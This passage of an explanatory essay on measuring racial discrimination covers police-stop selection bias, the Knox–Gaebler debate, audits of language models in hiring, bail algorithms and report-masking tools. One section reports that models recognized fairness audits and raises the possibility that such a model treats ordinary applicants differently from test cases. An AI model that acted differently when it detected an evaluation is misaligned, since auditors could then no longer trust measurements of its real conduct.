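Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to roughly 5 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2003 to 2013, using the same stop-and-frisk database as Fryer. They couldn't get a value for ρ from stop records alone, so they used an earlier study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss that compared stops with prior arrests. They calculated that about 32 percent of stops of Black civilians and 35 percent of stops of Hispanic civilians were minority-only.

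They checked this figure against an outcome test by Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), which compared how often stops of each group turned up evidence of the suspected crime. After adjustment for what officers could see beforehand, the rate was 3.8 percent for white suspects and 2.5 percent for Black suspects. If always-stop encounters succeed equally often for both groups, unproductive minority-only stops must account for the lower Black rate. Even if those stops never found anything, they would have to make up at least 34 percent (1 − 2.5/3.8) of stops of Black suspects. The two figures are close, although both come from police data and neither measures ρ directly.

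With ρ in hand, the effect of race among minority civilians whom police stopped is

force rate in minority stops − (1 − ρ) · force rate in white stops

The formula includes the factor (1 − ρ) because police could not have used force in the minority-only stops if those stops had not happened. In the example above, the formula gives 62.5 − 0.5 × 50 = 37.5 points.

Black and Hispanic civilians experienced force 779,894 times in the New York data. After adjusting for the recorded features of the stops, the naive method attributes about 75,000 of these incidents, or 10 percent, to race. The corrected method attributes about 307,000, or 39 percent.

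Knox and colleagues also estimated effects across all recorded stops, where only a range can be estimated. Comparing Black and white civilians, they reported a naive estimate of 23.5 extra uses of force per 1,000 stops and a corrected range of 87.0 to 96.7. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for these comparisons. The lower end of the range rises linearly with ρ, so it would be about 81 at the intended value. They say the error affects none of their substantive conclusions, and a change of that size supports that claim.

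Like the total effect, the corrected figures also include discrimination in the decision to stop someone. If an officer would have stopped a minority civilian but not a white one, all the force used in that stop counts as an effect of race, even if the officer would have used as much force on a white civilian after stopping them. The jump from 10 to 39 percent therefore shows how much it matters to include the stop decision. It doesn't show that the naive method mismeasures discrimination after the stop, which is the point in dispute with Gaebler and colleagues.

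### Must the biases cancel?

Gaebler and colleagues' paper began as a challenge to this article. They called the first version, from June 2020, *Deconstructing Claims of Post-Treatment Bias in Observational Studies of Discrimination*, and concluded that concerns about such bias "may be misplaced." They also accused Knox and colleagues of a mathematical error for calling their own assumptions necessary when subset ignorability was enough. In an August 2020 draft of their reply, Knox and colleagues conceded that some of their wording was imprecise, but maintained that they had meant the assumptions were necessary in realistic conditions, leaving aside implausible special cases.

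The reply then asks what subset ignorability requires of police stops. Knox and colleagues start with the most favorable case, in which minority and white civilians meet the police in identical circumstances, as if at random. Write A for always-stop encounters, J for minority-only and W for white-only, with p for how common each is and F for how often officers would use force after a stop. Subset ignorability holds exactly when

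(p_A·F_A + p_J·F_J) / (p_A + p_J) = (p_A·F_A + p_W·F_W) / (p_A + p_W)

The left side is the average force rate for the mixture found in minority stops, and the right side is the average for the mixture in white stops. The equation must hold both for the force rates that would apply if every civilian were a minority and for those that would apply if every civilian were white. If there are no white-only stops, it reduces to F_A = F_J, which means officers must be as likely to use force in jaywalking stops as in assault stops.

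With white-only stops, other solutions exist, but they require specific combinations of group sizes and force rates. In one of the reply's scenarios, the always-stop, minority-only and white-only groups make up 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 of potential stops, and the force rates for a minority civilian are 100, 75 and 50 percent. Both averages are then 83.3 percent, but changing any one of these numbers alone would make the averages unequal.

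Knox and colleagues prove that when minority and white encounters also differ from the outset in unrecorded ways, subset ignorability requires the resulting omitted-variable bias to cancel the selection bias exactly. They argue that exact cancellation has probability zero if the quantities follow any smooth distribution.

That argument correctly shows that the two kinds of stop are not identical, but a researcher needs to know how different they are. Ignorability almost never holds exactly in an observational study, and Gaebler and colleagues claim only that it may hold approximately. By the error formula above, if a third of minority stops are minority-only and force is 3 percentage points less common in them, the naive gap is off by 1 point. If the difference is 60 points, the gap is off by 20.

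The need for cancellation also depends on a particular causal structure. An unrecorded factor, such as the officer's suspicion, must influence both the stop and the force, and race must influence the stop. The reply lists structures in which subset ignorability holds automatically:

- No unrecorded factor influences either decision.
- Race does not influence who enters the records.
- Unrecorded factors influence the first decision or the second, but none influences both.

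Knox and colleagues find all of these implausible for police violence, but they allow that such justifications may be useful in other settings.

### What the counterexamples establish

Gaebler and colleagues tried several times to construct a counterexample to the original article. According to Knox and colleagues, the first included no unrecorded factor that influenced both decisions. The second left out the effect of race on the first decision, and Gaebler and colleagues withdrew it.

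The final paper includes an example in which all the disputed influences are present. Gaebler and colleagues imagine an unrecorded factor Q that takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often and is unrelated to race. Police arrest every Black person with Q = 1 or Q = 3, and half of the white people with Q = 1 or Q = 2. Prosecutors charge only arrestees with Q = 1. They always charge those they perceive as Black, and charge those they perceive as white half the time. Half of the arrestees in each racial group have Q = 1, so the charging rate is 50 percent for Black arrestees and 25 percent for white arrestees. The 25-point gap equals the true second-stage effect.

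The example shows that the stronger assumptions in the original article are not strictly necessary. It gives no reason to expect the same balance in real arrests, because Gaebler and colleagues chose the numbers to produce it. If Q = 3 were twice as common as Q = 1, only a third of Black arrestees would have Q = 1, and the balance would fail. The example also requires police to arrest some white people whom they would have let go if they were Black. Knox and colleagues assume this never happens.

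Another example in the same appendix supports the critics. In it, police would arrest everyone they perceived as Black but only half of those they perceived as white, and race is unrelated to anything else. Prosecutors charge every arrestee in the records, so the naive gap in charging rates is zero. But police would arrest some people only if they perceived them as Black, and the records don't show how prosecutors would treat those people if they were perceived as white. If prosecutors would then charge them with probability α, the second-stage effect is (1 − α)/3, so the same records are consistent with any effect from zero to 33 percentage points. Gaebler and colleagues' own example thus proves that arrest records may not reveal later discrimination even if race is as good as random when the encounter begins.

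### One officer or two decision-makers

Gaebler and colleagues first stated that their formal results held whether there was one decision-maker or two. In the 2022 published version, they are more cautious, saying that it "may be possible" to apply the framework to one decision-maker and calling officer use of force a challenging case. They also now describe any bias from selection as omitted-variable bias, because the prosecutor perceives race after the arrest.

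In the jaywalking example, both descriptions fit. The offense is an omitted variable, and recording it would make the assaults comparable. But the two groups on the street had the same mix of offenses, and the mix differed in the records only because police stopped people selectively. A researcher who asked only whether minority and white civilians behave differently would miss the problem. Calling it omitted-variable bias is useful if it leads researchers to ask what differs among the people in the records, but the label could also make them forget how those people got there.

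The number of decision-makers matters because it affects whether an unrecorded factor can influence both decisions. An officer may stop a man because he seems threatening, use force a minute later for the same reason, and never write that suspicion down. If a prosecutor works only from a file, the officer's suspicion can influence the charge only through what the file contains. If the researcher adjusts for everything in the file, no unrecorded factor influences both decisions. According to the reply, this is one of the structures in which subset ignorability holds automatically, so the framework's central example does not depend on a chance cancellation.

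This protection is weaker when the researcher lacks part of the prosecutor's file, as in the county study. An officer's suspicion may then affect both the arrest and a part of the report that the prosecutor read but the researcher never saw. The study of charging decisions therefore has some of the same weakness as studies of force, but probably less, because its dataset included much of what prosecutors knew.

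Knox and colleagues also object to the second-stage effect itself. They imagine replacing one civilian with another, so the effect depends on how much force an officer would use against a white jaywalker whom the officer would never have stopped. Gaebler and colleagues answer that their effect doesn't require imagining a forced arrest, because it concerns only people whom officers did arrest. This answer is more convincing for the prosecutor than for an officer who has been looking at the civilian throughout.

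### When the bias runs upward

The original article shows that, under its assumptions, selection can only hide discrimination against minorities. The direction of the selection bias depends on the assumption that officers are at least as likely to use force in always-stop encounters as in minority-only ones. That assumption sounds safe when the examples are assault and jaywalking. Knox and colleagues refer readers to work by Macartan Humphreys on how changing their assumptions changes the bias.

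Suppose a department's most aggressive officers make most of its minority-only stops. Force occurs in 20 percent of always-stop encounters if the civilian is a minority and 10 percent if white. In minority-only encounters, the rates are 60 and 30 percent. If the two kinds of encounter are equally common, and police meet equal numbers of each group, the naive gap is 40 − 10 = 30 points, while the true second-stage effect is 16.7 points. The naive estimate would still be too high if these numbers changed slightly.

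Among the New York results, the corrected range for all stops depends on this assumption. In the aggressive-officer example, the lower end of that range would be 33.3 points, although the true effect of race across all stops, including its effect on the stop itself, is 26.7, and the correction would make the estimate worse. The formula for minority stops alone still gives the right answer, 35 points, because it doesn't compare force in the two kinds of encounter. This objection therefore doesn't affect the 39 percent figure, which still depends on ρ and on the recorded features making minority and white encounters comparable.

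### Estimates that need less

Researchers who doubt subset ignorability can report a range instead of a single number. Knox and colleagues derive the narrowest range for the effect across all stops that is consistent with the data, their assumptions and a given ρ. In the jaywalking example, the range runs from 29.2 to 41.7 points, which includes the true effect of 41.7 but not the naive estimate of 12.5. This range depends on the assumption that minority and white encounters are comparable before the stop, once the researcher adjusts for recorded features. Knox and colleagues say the range is too wide to be informative without this assumption. Gaebler and colleagues see little reason to believe it when the records cover only what the second decision-maker knew. Each side therefore relies on a comparability assumption that the other doubts, at a different point in the process.

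Researchers would not need to borrow a value for ρ if they counted the encounters that did not lead to a stop. Knox and colleagues propose sampling passing cars with highway cameras and matching their license plates to police records. In the jaywalking example, police stopped all 200 minority civilians and half of the 200 white civilians. Multiplying each group's force rate by its stop rate gives 62.5 percent for minority civilians and 25 percent for white civilians, so the total effect is 37.5 percentage points.

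Estimating a ratio requires even less information. Zhao and colleagues developed a method for estimating a causal risk ratio, the factor by which being a minority multiplies a civilian's risk of force. Knox and colleagues note that this method doesn't require knowing what fraction of all encounters end in a stop. Here the ratio is 62.5/25, or 2.5. It also equals the ratio of force rates in the stop records (62.5/50 = 1.25) multiplied by the ratio of the groups' stop rates (2). Calculating the second ratio requires only the racial mix of stops and the racial mix of encounters, which an outside survey might approximate. A poor approximation would make the estimated risk ratio inaccurate too.

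None of these methods recovers the second-stage effect. Knox and colleagues point out that even with complete camera data, a researcher would need to account for the officer's state of mind to separate discrimination in the stop from discrimination afterward. Researchers can sometimes do better by studying encounters that officers did not choose. One study they cite, by Jeremy West, uses traffic accidents and argues that whether the responding officer is the same race as the motorist is close to random. Another approach compares traffic stops made before sunset with those made after, when officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race.

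## What the framework means for auditing algorithms

The 2022 paper by Gaebler and colleagues is about people's decisions and doesn't set out a way to audit algorithms. In other work, Gaebler and Goel tested language models that rate job applicants, and both have written with Shroff about disparate impact and mathematical definitions of fairness. One can infer from the 2022 paper's definitions that an auditor could put an algorithm in the prosecutor's place as the decision-maker and measure its response to race. This is useful because the auditor must then specify which decision and which effect of race the audit measures.

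### Running the same file twice

A researcher can observe only one of a prosecutor's two potential decisions in each case, but an auditor with access to a model can run it on both versions of the file. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor observes both potential outcomes for every file, and the average difference is the second-stage effect of the changed input among those files. If the output varies, the auditor can average over repeated runs. The auditor doesn't need to assume subset ignorability, because each comparison is between two versions of the same file.

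The auditor still has to decide which inputs convey race. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one picked at random from three similar Texas universities. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Eight language models then rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

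When asked to state each applicant's race and gender, the models gave the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time in most cases. They rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The researchers varied the setup for one model, GPT-3.5, and the pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that later training intended to correct bias in the models may have caused the pattern.

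*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and emergency patients. The requests used names to signal race and gender, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Names that signal a Black applicant raised ratings by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. For rankings in lending and medical triage, the study was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one found in earlier research.

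One of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments shows how an auditor can lose the advantage of testing the same application under different names. With reworded instructions, Black job applicants seemed to score about 0.3 points lower than white applicants. But in that part of the data, the Black and white names appeared on different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect shrank to about 0.01 points, so the apparent penalty was omitted-variable bias from differences between the applications.

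The models also recognized the tests. When a request showed the same profile under four names from different racial groups, the models ranked all four equally every time. When they were then asked an open-ended question about the request's purpose, 89 percent of their answers described a fairness or bias test. The ties may simply reflect the identical profiles, since the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. But a model that recognizes an audit might treat ordinary applicants differently. Mixing profiles of varying quality made the purpose much less obvious, with only 2 percent of open-ended answers mentioning fairness or bias.

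Even a well-disguised audit measures only the effect of the inputs the auditor changed. Some scholars also deny that race can be separated from the rest of a person's file.

### A model that never sees race

A model that never receives a name will pass this test, regardless of how its decisions affect different groups. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues give the same warning. When they removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the differences in selection rates hardly changed, and language models could still infer applicants' demographics accurately.

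A model doesn't even have to infer race to produce a disparate impact. It only has to use a feature that differs by race among people who should get the same decision. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, study this in New York City's bail courts. They define a defendant's misconduct potential as whether the person would miss court or face a new arrest if released before trial. An algorithm discriminates, by their definition, if it gives Black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. For a score that adds up weighted features, the gap is

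Δ = Σₖ Γₖβₖ

where βₖ is the weight on feature k, and Γₖ is the average difference in that feature between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose that, because of past bias in policing, Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same potential. If each conviction adds 4 percentage points to the predicted risk, this feature alone raises Black defendants' scores by 2 points, although the algorithm never uses race.

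Courts learn how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases them, so these records have a selection problem too. Arnold and colleagues address this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge is that lenient, so the researchers extrapolate from the most lenient judges.

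They find that a conventional algorithm gives Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8 percent) higher than it gives white defendants with the same misconduct potential. In an earlier paper, from 2021, they measured release recommendations instead and found that an algorithm trained without race recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with equal misconduct potential. Scores and recommendations are different outputs, so the smaller recent figure doesn't mean that the problem has shrunk.

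To remove the gap, Arnold and colleagues subtract Γₖ from each feature for Black defendants before fitting the model. The new model's mean squared error in predicting misconduct is also 12.1 percent lower, because it corrects for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. But the adjustment uses race explicitly, and they acknowledge that it might expose a court to a claim of disparate treatment. An auditor who switched only the race input would therefore generally see the corrected score change and the conventional score stay the same, and would fail the model designed to remove the disparate impact while passing the one that has it.

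### Which differences to adjust for

An auditor looking for disparate impact has to decide which differences between people justify different decisions. In Grossman, Nyarko and Goel's detention study, adjusting for the charge hid part of the disparity, an example of included-variable bias. Shroff and three co-authors developed a remedy for this bias in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung et al., 2018).

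They use *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971, to explain the problem. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited Black employees' chances, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. The invented figures below follow a simple model of the case from a later version of the work, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Black and white employees have equal experience, and the company promotes half of those with a diploma and nobody else.

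| | Black employees promoted | White employees promoted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma | 150 of 300 (50%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 0 points |
| No diploma | 0 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 0 points |
| Everyone | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 20 points |

A regression that adjusts for the diploma shows no gap. That result is correct for disparate treatment, but it misses the disparate impact of the diploma rule, which appears as a 20-point gap when the regression adjusts only for experience.

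Leaving out the diploma works here because the model assumes that it is irrelevant to the job. In real data almost every feature helps a little to predict performance, so an analyst can't simply sort features into relevant and irrelevant ones. Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression instead:

1. Use all the available features, including race, to estimate the outcome that could justify the decision.
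2. Compare decisions across racial groups among people with the same estimate, without adjusting for the features separately.
3. Work out how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

A diploma then counts for as much as it predicts job performance, and no more.

Jung and colleagues applied this approach to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon, so the chance of finding one is a reasonable measure of whether a frisk is justified. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.2 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people after adjustment for nearly everything on record, and about twice as high after adjustment for only the estimated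 chance of finding a weapon.

The difference arises partly because the fuller regression adjusts for factors such as "furtive movements," which correlate with race but poorly predict weapons. The risk-adjusted gap is larger than the raw one because stopped white people were more likely to have a weapon (2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent of stopped Black people and 1.7 percent of stopped Hispanic people). A gap would remain even if officers had relied on an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

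An auditor can use the same method on an algorithm's decisions if those decisions have a clear and measurable purpose. The results won't always agree with Arnold and colleagues' measure. Jung and colleagues compare people whose risk is the same as far as a decision-maker could estimate, whereas Arnold and colleagues compare people who would actually behave the same way. In the later paper, Jung and colleagues object that comparing people with the same actual outcomes can make a sound decision look discriminatory.

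Suppose every defendant has either a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of missing court, and each person's score equals their true risk. Half of Black defendants and a fifth of white defendants have the higher risk. Among defendants who would in fact come to court, the average score is 24 percent for Black defendants and 15 percent for white defendants. Arnold and colleagues would count this as discrimination, although any two people with the same risk get the same score.

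The objection is right about the decision-maker, who can't know the future. But the Black defendants who would have come to court still face higher scores on average, and Arnold and colleagues' figure measures that burden. Risk adjustment can also miss a real problem, because a court's decisions may look justified if the court never collects information that would identify low-risk Black defendants and the auditor doesn't have it either.

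### A risk score followed by a judge

Shroff has said that predictive tools should aid a person's decision, not replace it. When a judge uses a risk score this way, an audit of the score covers only part of the process. Auditors could use the framework's two stages to divide the work, though this application is again an inference.

The auditor can rerun the scoring tool with different inputs but can't rerun the judge, so measuring the judge's disparate treatment requires assuming subset ignorability. That assumption could fail if the judge learns things in court that the records leave out. If the tool produces the score before the judge perceives the defendant's race, the auditor can adjust for the score even if it is biased, just as a researcher studying prosecutors can adjust for a biased police report. Unlike a score alone, a hiring tool that rejects applicants before a manager sees them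 removes people from the records, so an audit of the manager covers only the applicants the tool let through.

An audit of a risk assessment tool and an audit of the judge who uses it can both find no discrimination even when the process as a whole discriminates. Suppose a tool that doesn't use race gives high-risk scores to 50 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The judge detains 60 percent of the people with high scores and 10 percent of the others, whatever their race. Switching race in the tool's input doesn't change the scores, and comparing defendants with the same score shows no racial difference in detention rates. Yet the judge detains 35 percent of these Black defendants and 25 percent of these white defendants.

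To find this gap, the auditor has to compare the final decisions without adjusting for the score. Even that comparison wouldn't show what the tool had changed, because judges working without it might have produced a larger gap. A court could measure the tool's effect by randomizing which cases come with a score. Arnold and colleagues cite several studies of algorithms used alongside human decision-makers, which found mixed effects on both racial disparities and accuracy. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That is a good reason to audit final decisions too, but an audit of the tool can still find a disparity that the tool introduces.

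An algorithm can also intervene by changing what the human decision-maker sees. In 2021, Alex Chohlas-Wood, Goel and others described a tool that masks race-related information in police reports before prosecutors read them. California now requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a masked report. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluate bc2, a newer tool that uses a language model for the masking. Prosecutors' offices used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

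In the framework's terms, masking tries to stop the race a prosecutor perceives (Z) from affecting the charge (Y). It works only to the extent that prosecutors can't guess race from what remains. In tests on police reports from across the country, 3.3 percent of narratives still contained at least one item that California requires bc2 to remove. Walia and colleagues also tested how well a statistical model could tell which of two reports from the same county concerned a non-white arrestee. Random guessing would be right half the time.

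| Information available to the model | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Unmasked report | 82% |
| After the masking that California requires | 70% |
| After bc2 also masks locations, hair and eye color | 63% |
| County, alleged offense and other basic facts only | 53% |

The legal minimum therefore leaves much information about race in the file. Some clues have to stay because a prosecutor may need to read a victim's exact words. Walia and colleagues have also finished a randomized trial of how masking affects charging decisions, which is a more direct test. Masking can't undo a biased arrest or correct a false report, and it would do little about a disparate impact like the one in the county drug cases, where prosecutors already charged both groups at nearly the same rate.

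### Fairness definitions as design rules

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Shroff, Hamed Nilforoshan, Gaebler and Goel argue against requiring an algorithm to satisfy a causal definition of fairness from the start, which is an alternative to auditing it afterward. They sort the definitions into two families. One limits disparities among people with the same potential outcomes, for example by requiring a college to admit equal shares of the Black and white applicants who would graduate if admitted. The other limits the effect of race on the decision, sometimes including effects that pass through schooling or test scores.

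Shroff and co-authors prove that policies satisfying these causal definitions of fairness are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder within a broad class would prefer. In their college admissions example, the class includes everyone with neutral or positive preferences for both academic preparation and diversity.

For example, a rule might require the groups to have equal admission rates both among applicants who would graduate and among those who wouldn't. Efficient policies here set a cutoff for each group and admit the applicants above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, the only choice left is how to divide the places between the groups. The rule imposes two equations, and a single choice will satisfy both only by coincidence.

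One prominent definition that limits the effect of race would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Roughly, the definition requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance they would have had as a member of another group, with whatever test scores they would then have had. Since no one has a better chance than the applicants most likely to be admitted, the average for their counterparts in the other group can match theirs only if every possible counterpart has that same chance. The same reasoning then applies to those counterparts, and so on until every applicant has the same chance.

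Suppose 1,000 people, 200 of them from a minority group, apply for 250 places. A lottery would admit about 50 minority applicants. The college could instead admit the 60 best-prepared minority applicants and the 190 best-prepared others, and normally get a more diverse and better-prepared class. The lottery would thus give minority applicants about 10 fewer places than the college was willing to give them.

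*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes a similar case against a wider range of definitions of fairness, including ones that don't use causal language. Sam Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote the first version, and Shroff, Gaebler and Nilforoshan joined them for the 2023 version. They recommend that designers compare the likely consequences of different policies in each setting and choose among them directly, as policymakers would.

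Arnold and colleagues' bail model, which became both fairer and more accurate, doesn't contradict the theorem. It outperformed a conventional model trained on incomplete outcomes, and a designer could build a better model than that without the fairness constraint. The proof has a more serious limitation: it shows that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is. Knox and colleagues' argument that biases almost never cancel exactly has the same weakness. A policy that nearly satisfies a fairness definition might be only slightly worse than the best alternative.

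Defenders of the definitions can also reply that equal treatment is a constraint on how an institution may pursue its goals, not a preference to weigh against others. Someone who thinks it wrong to set different cutoffs by race will reject a policy that does so, even if it produces a more diverse and better-prepared class. US colleges may also be legally barred from using such a policy, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that they may not explicitly consider race in admissions.

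This reply is convincing against the claim that nobody could reasonably prefer a constrained policy. It does much less to defend a definition that requires a lottery, because few people who care about equal treatment think it obliges a college to ignore qualifications. The theorem applies to definitions used as decision rules, so an auditor can still use the same definitions to measure disparities and then look for the cause.
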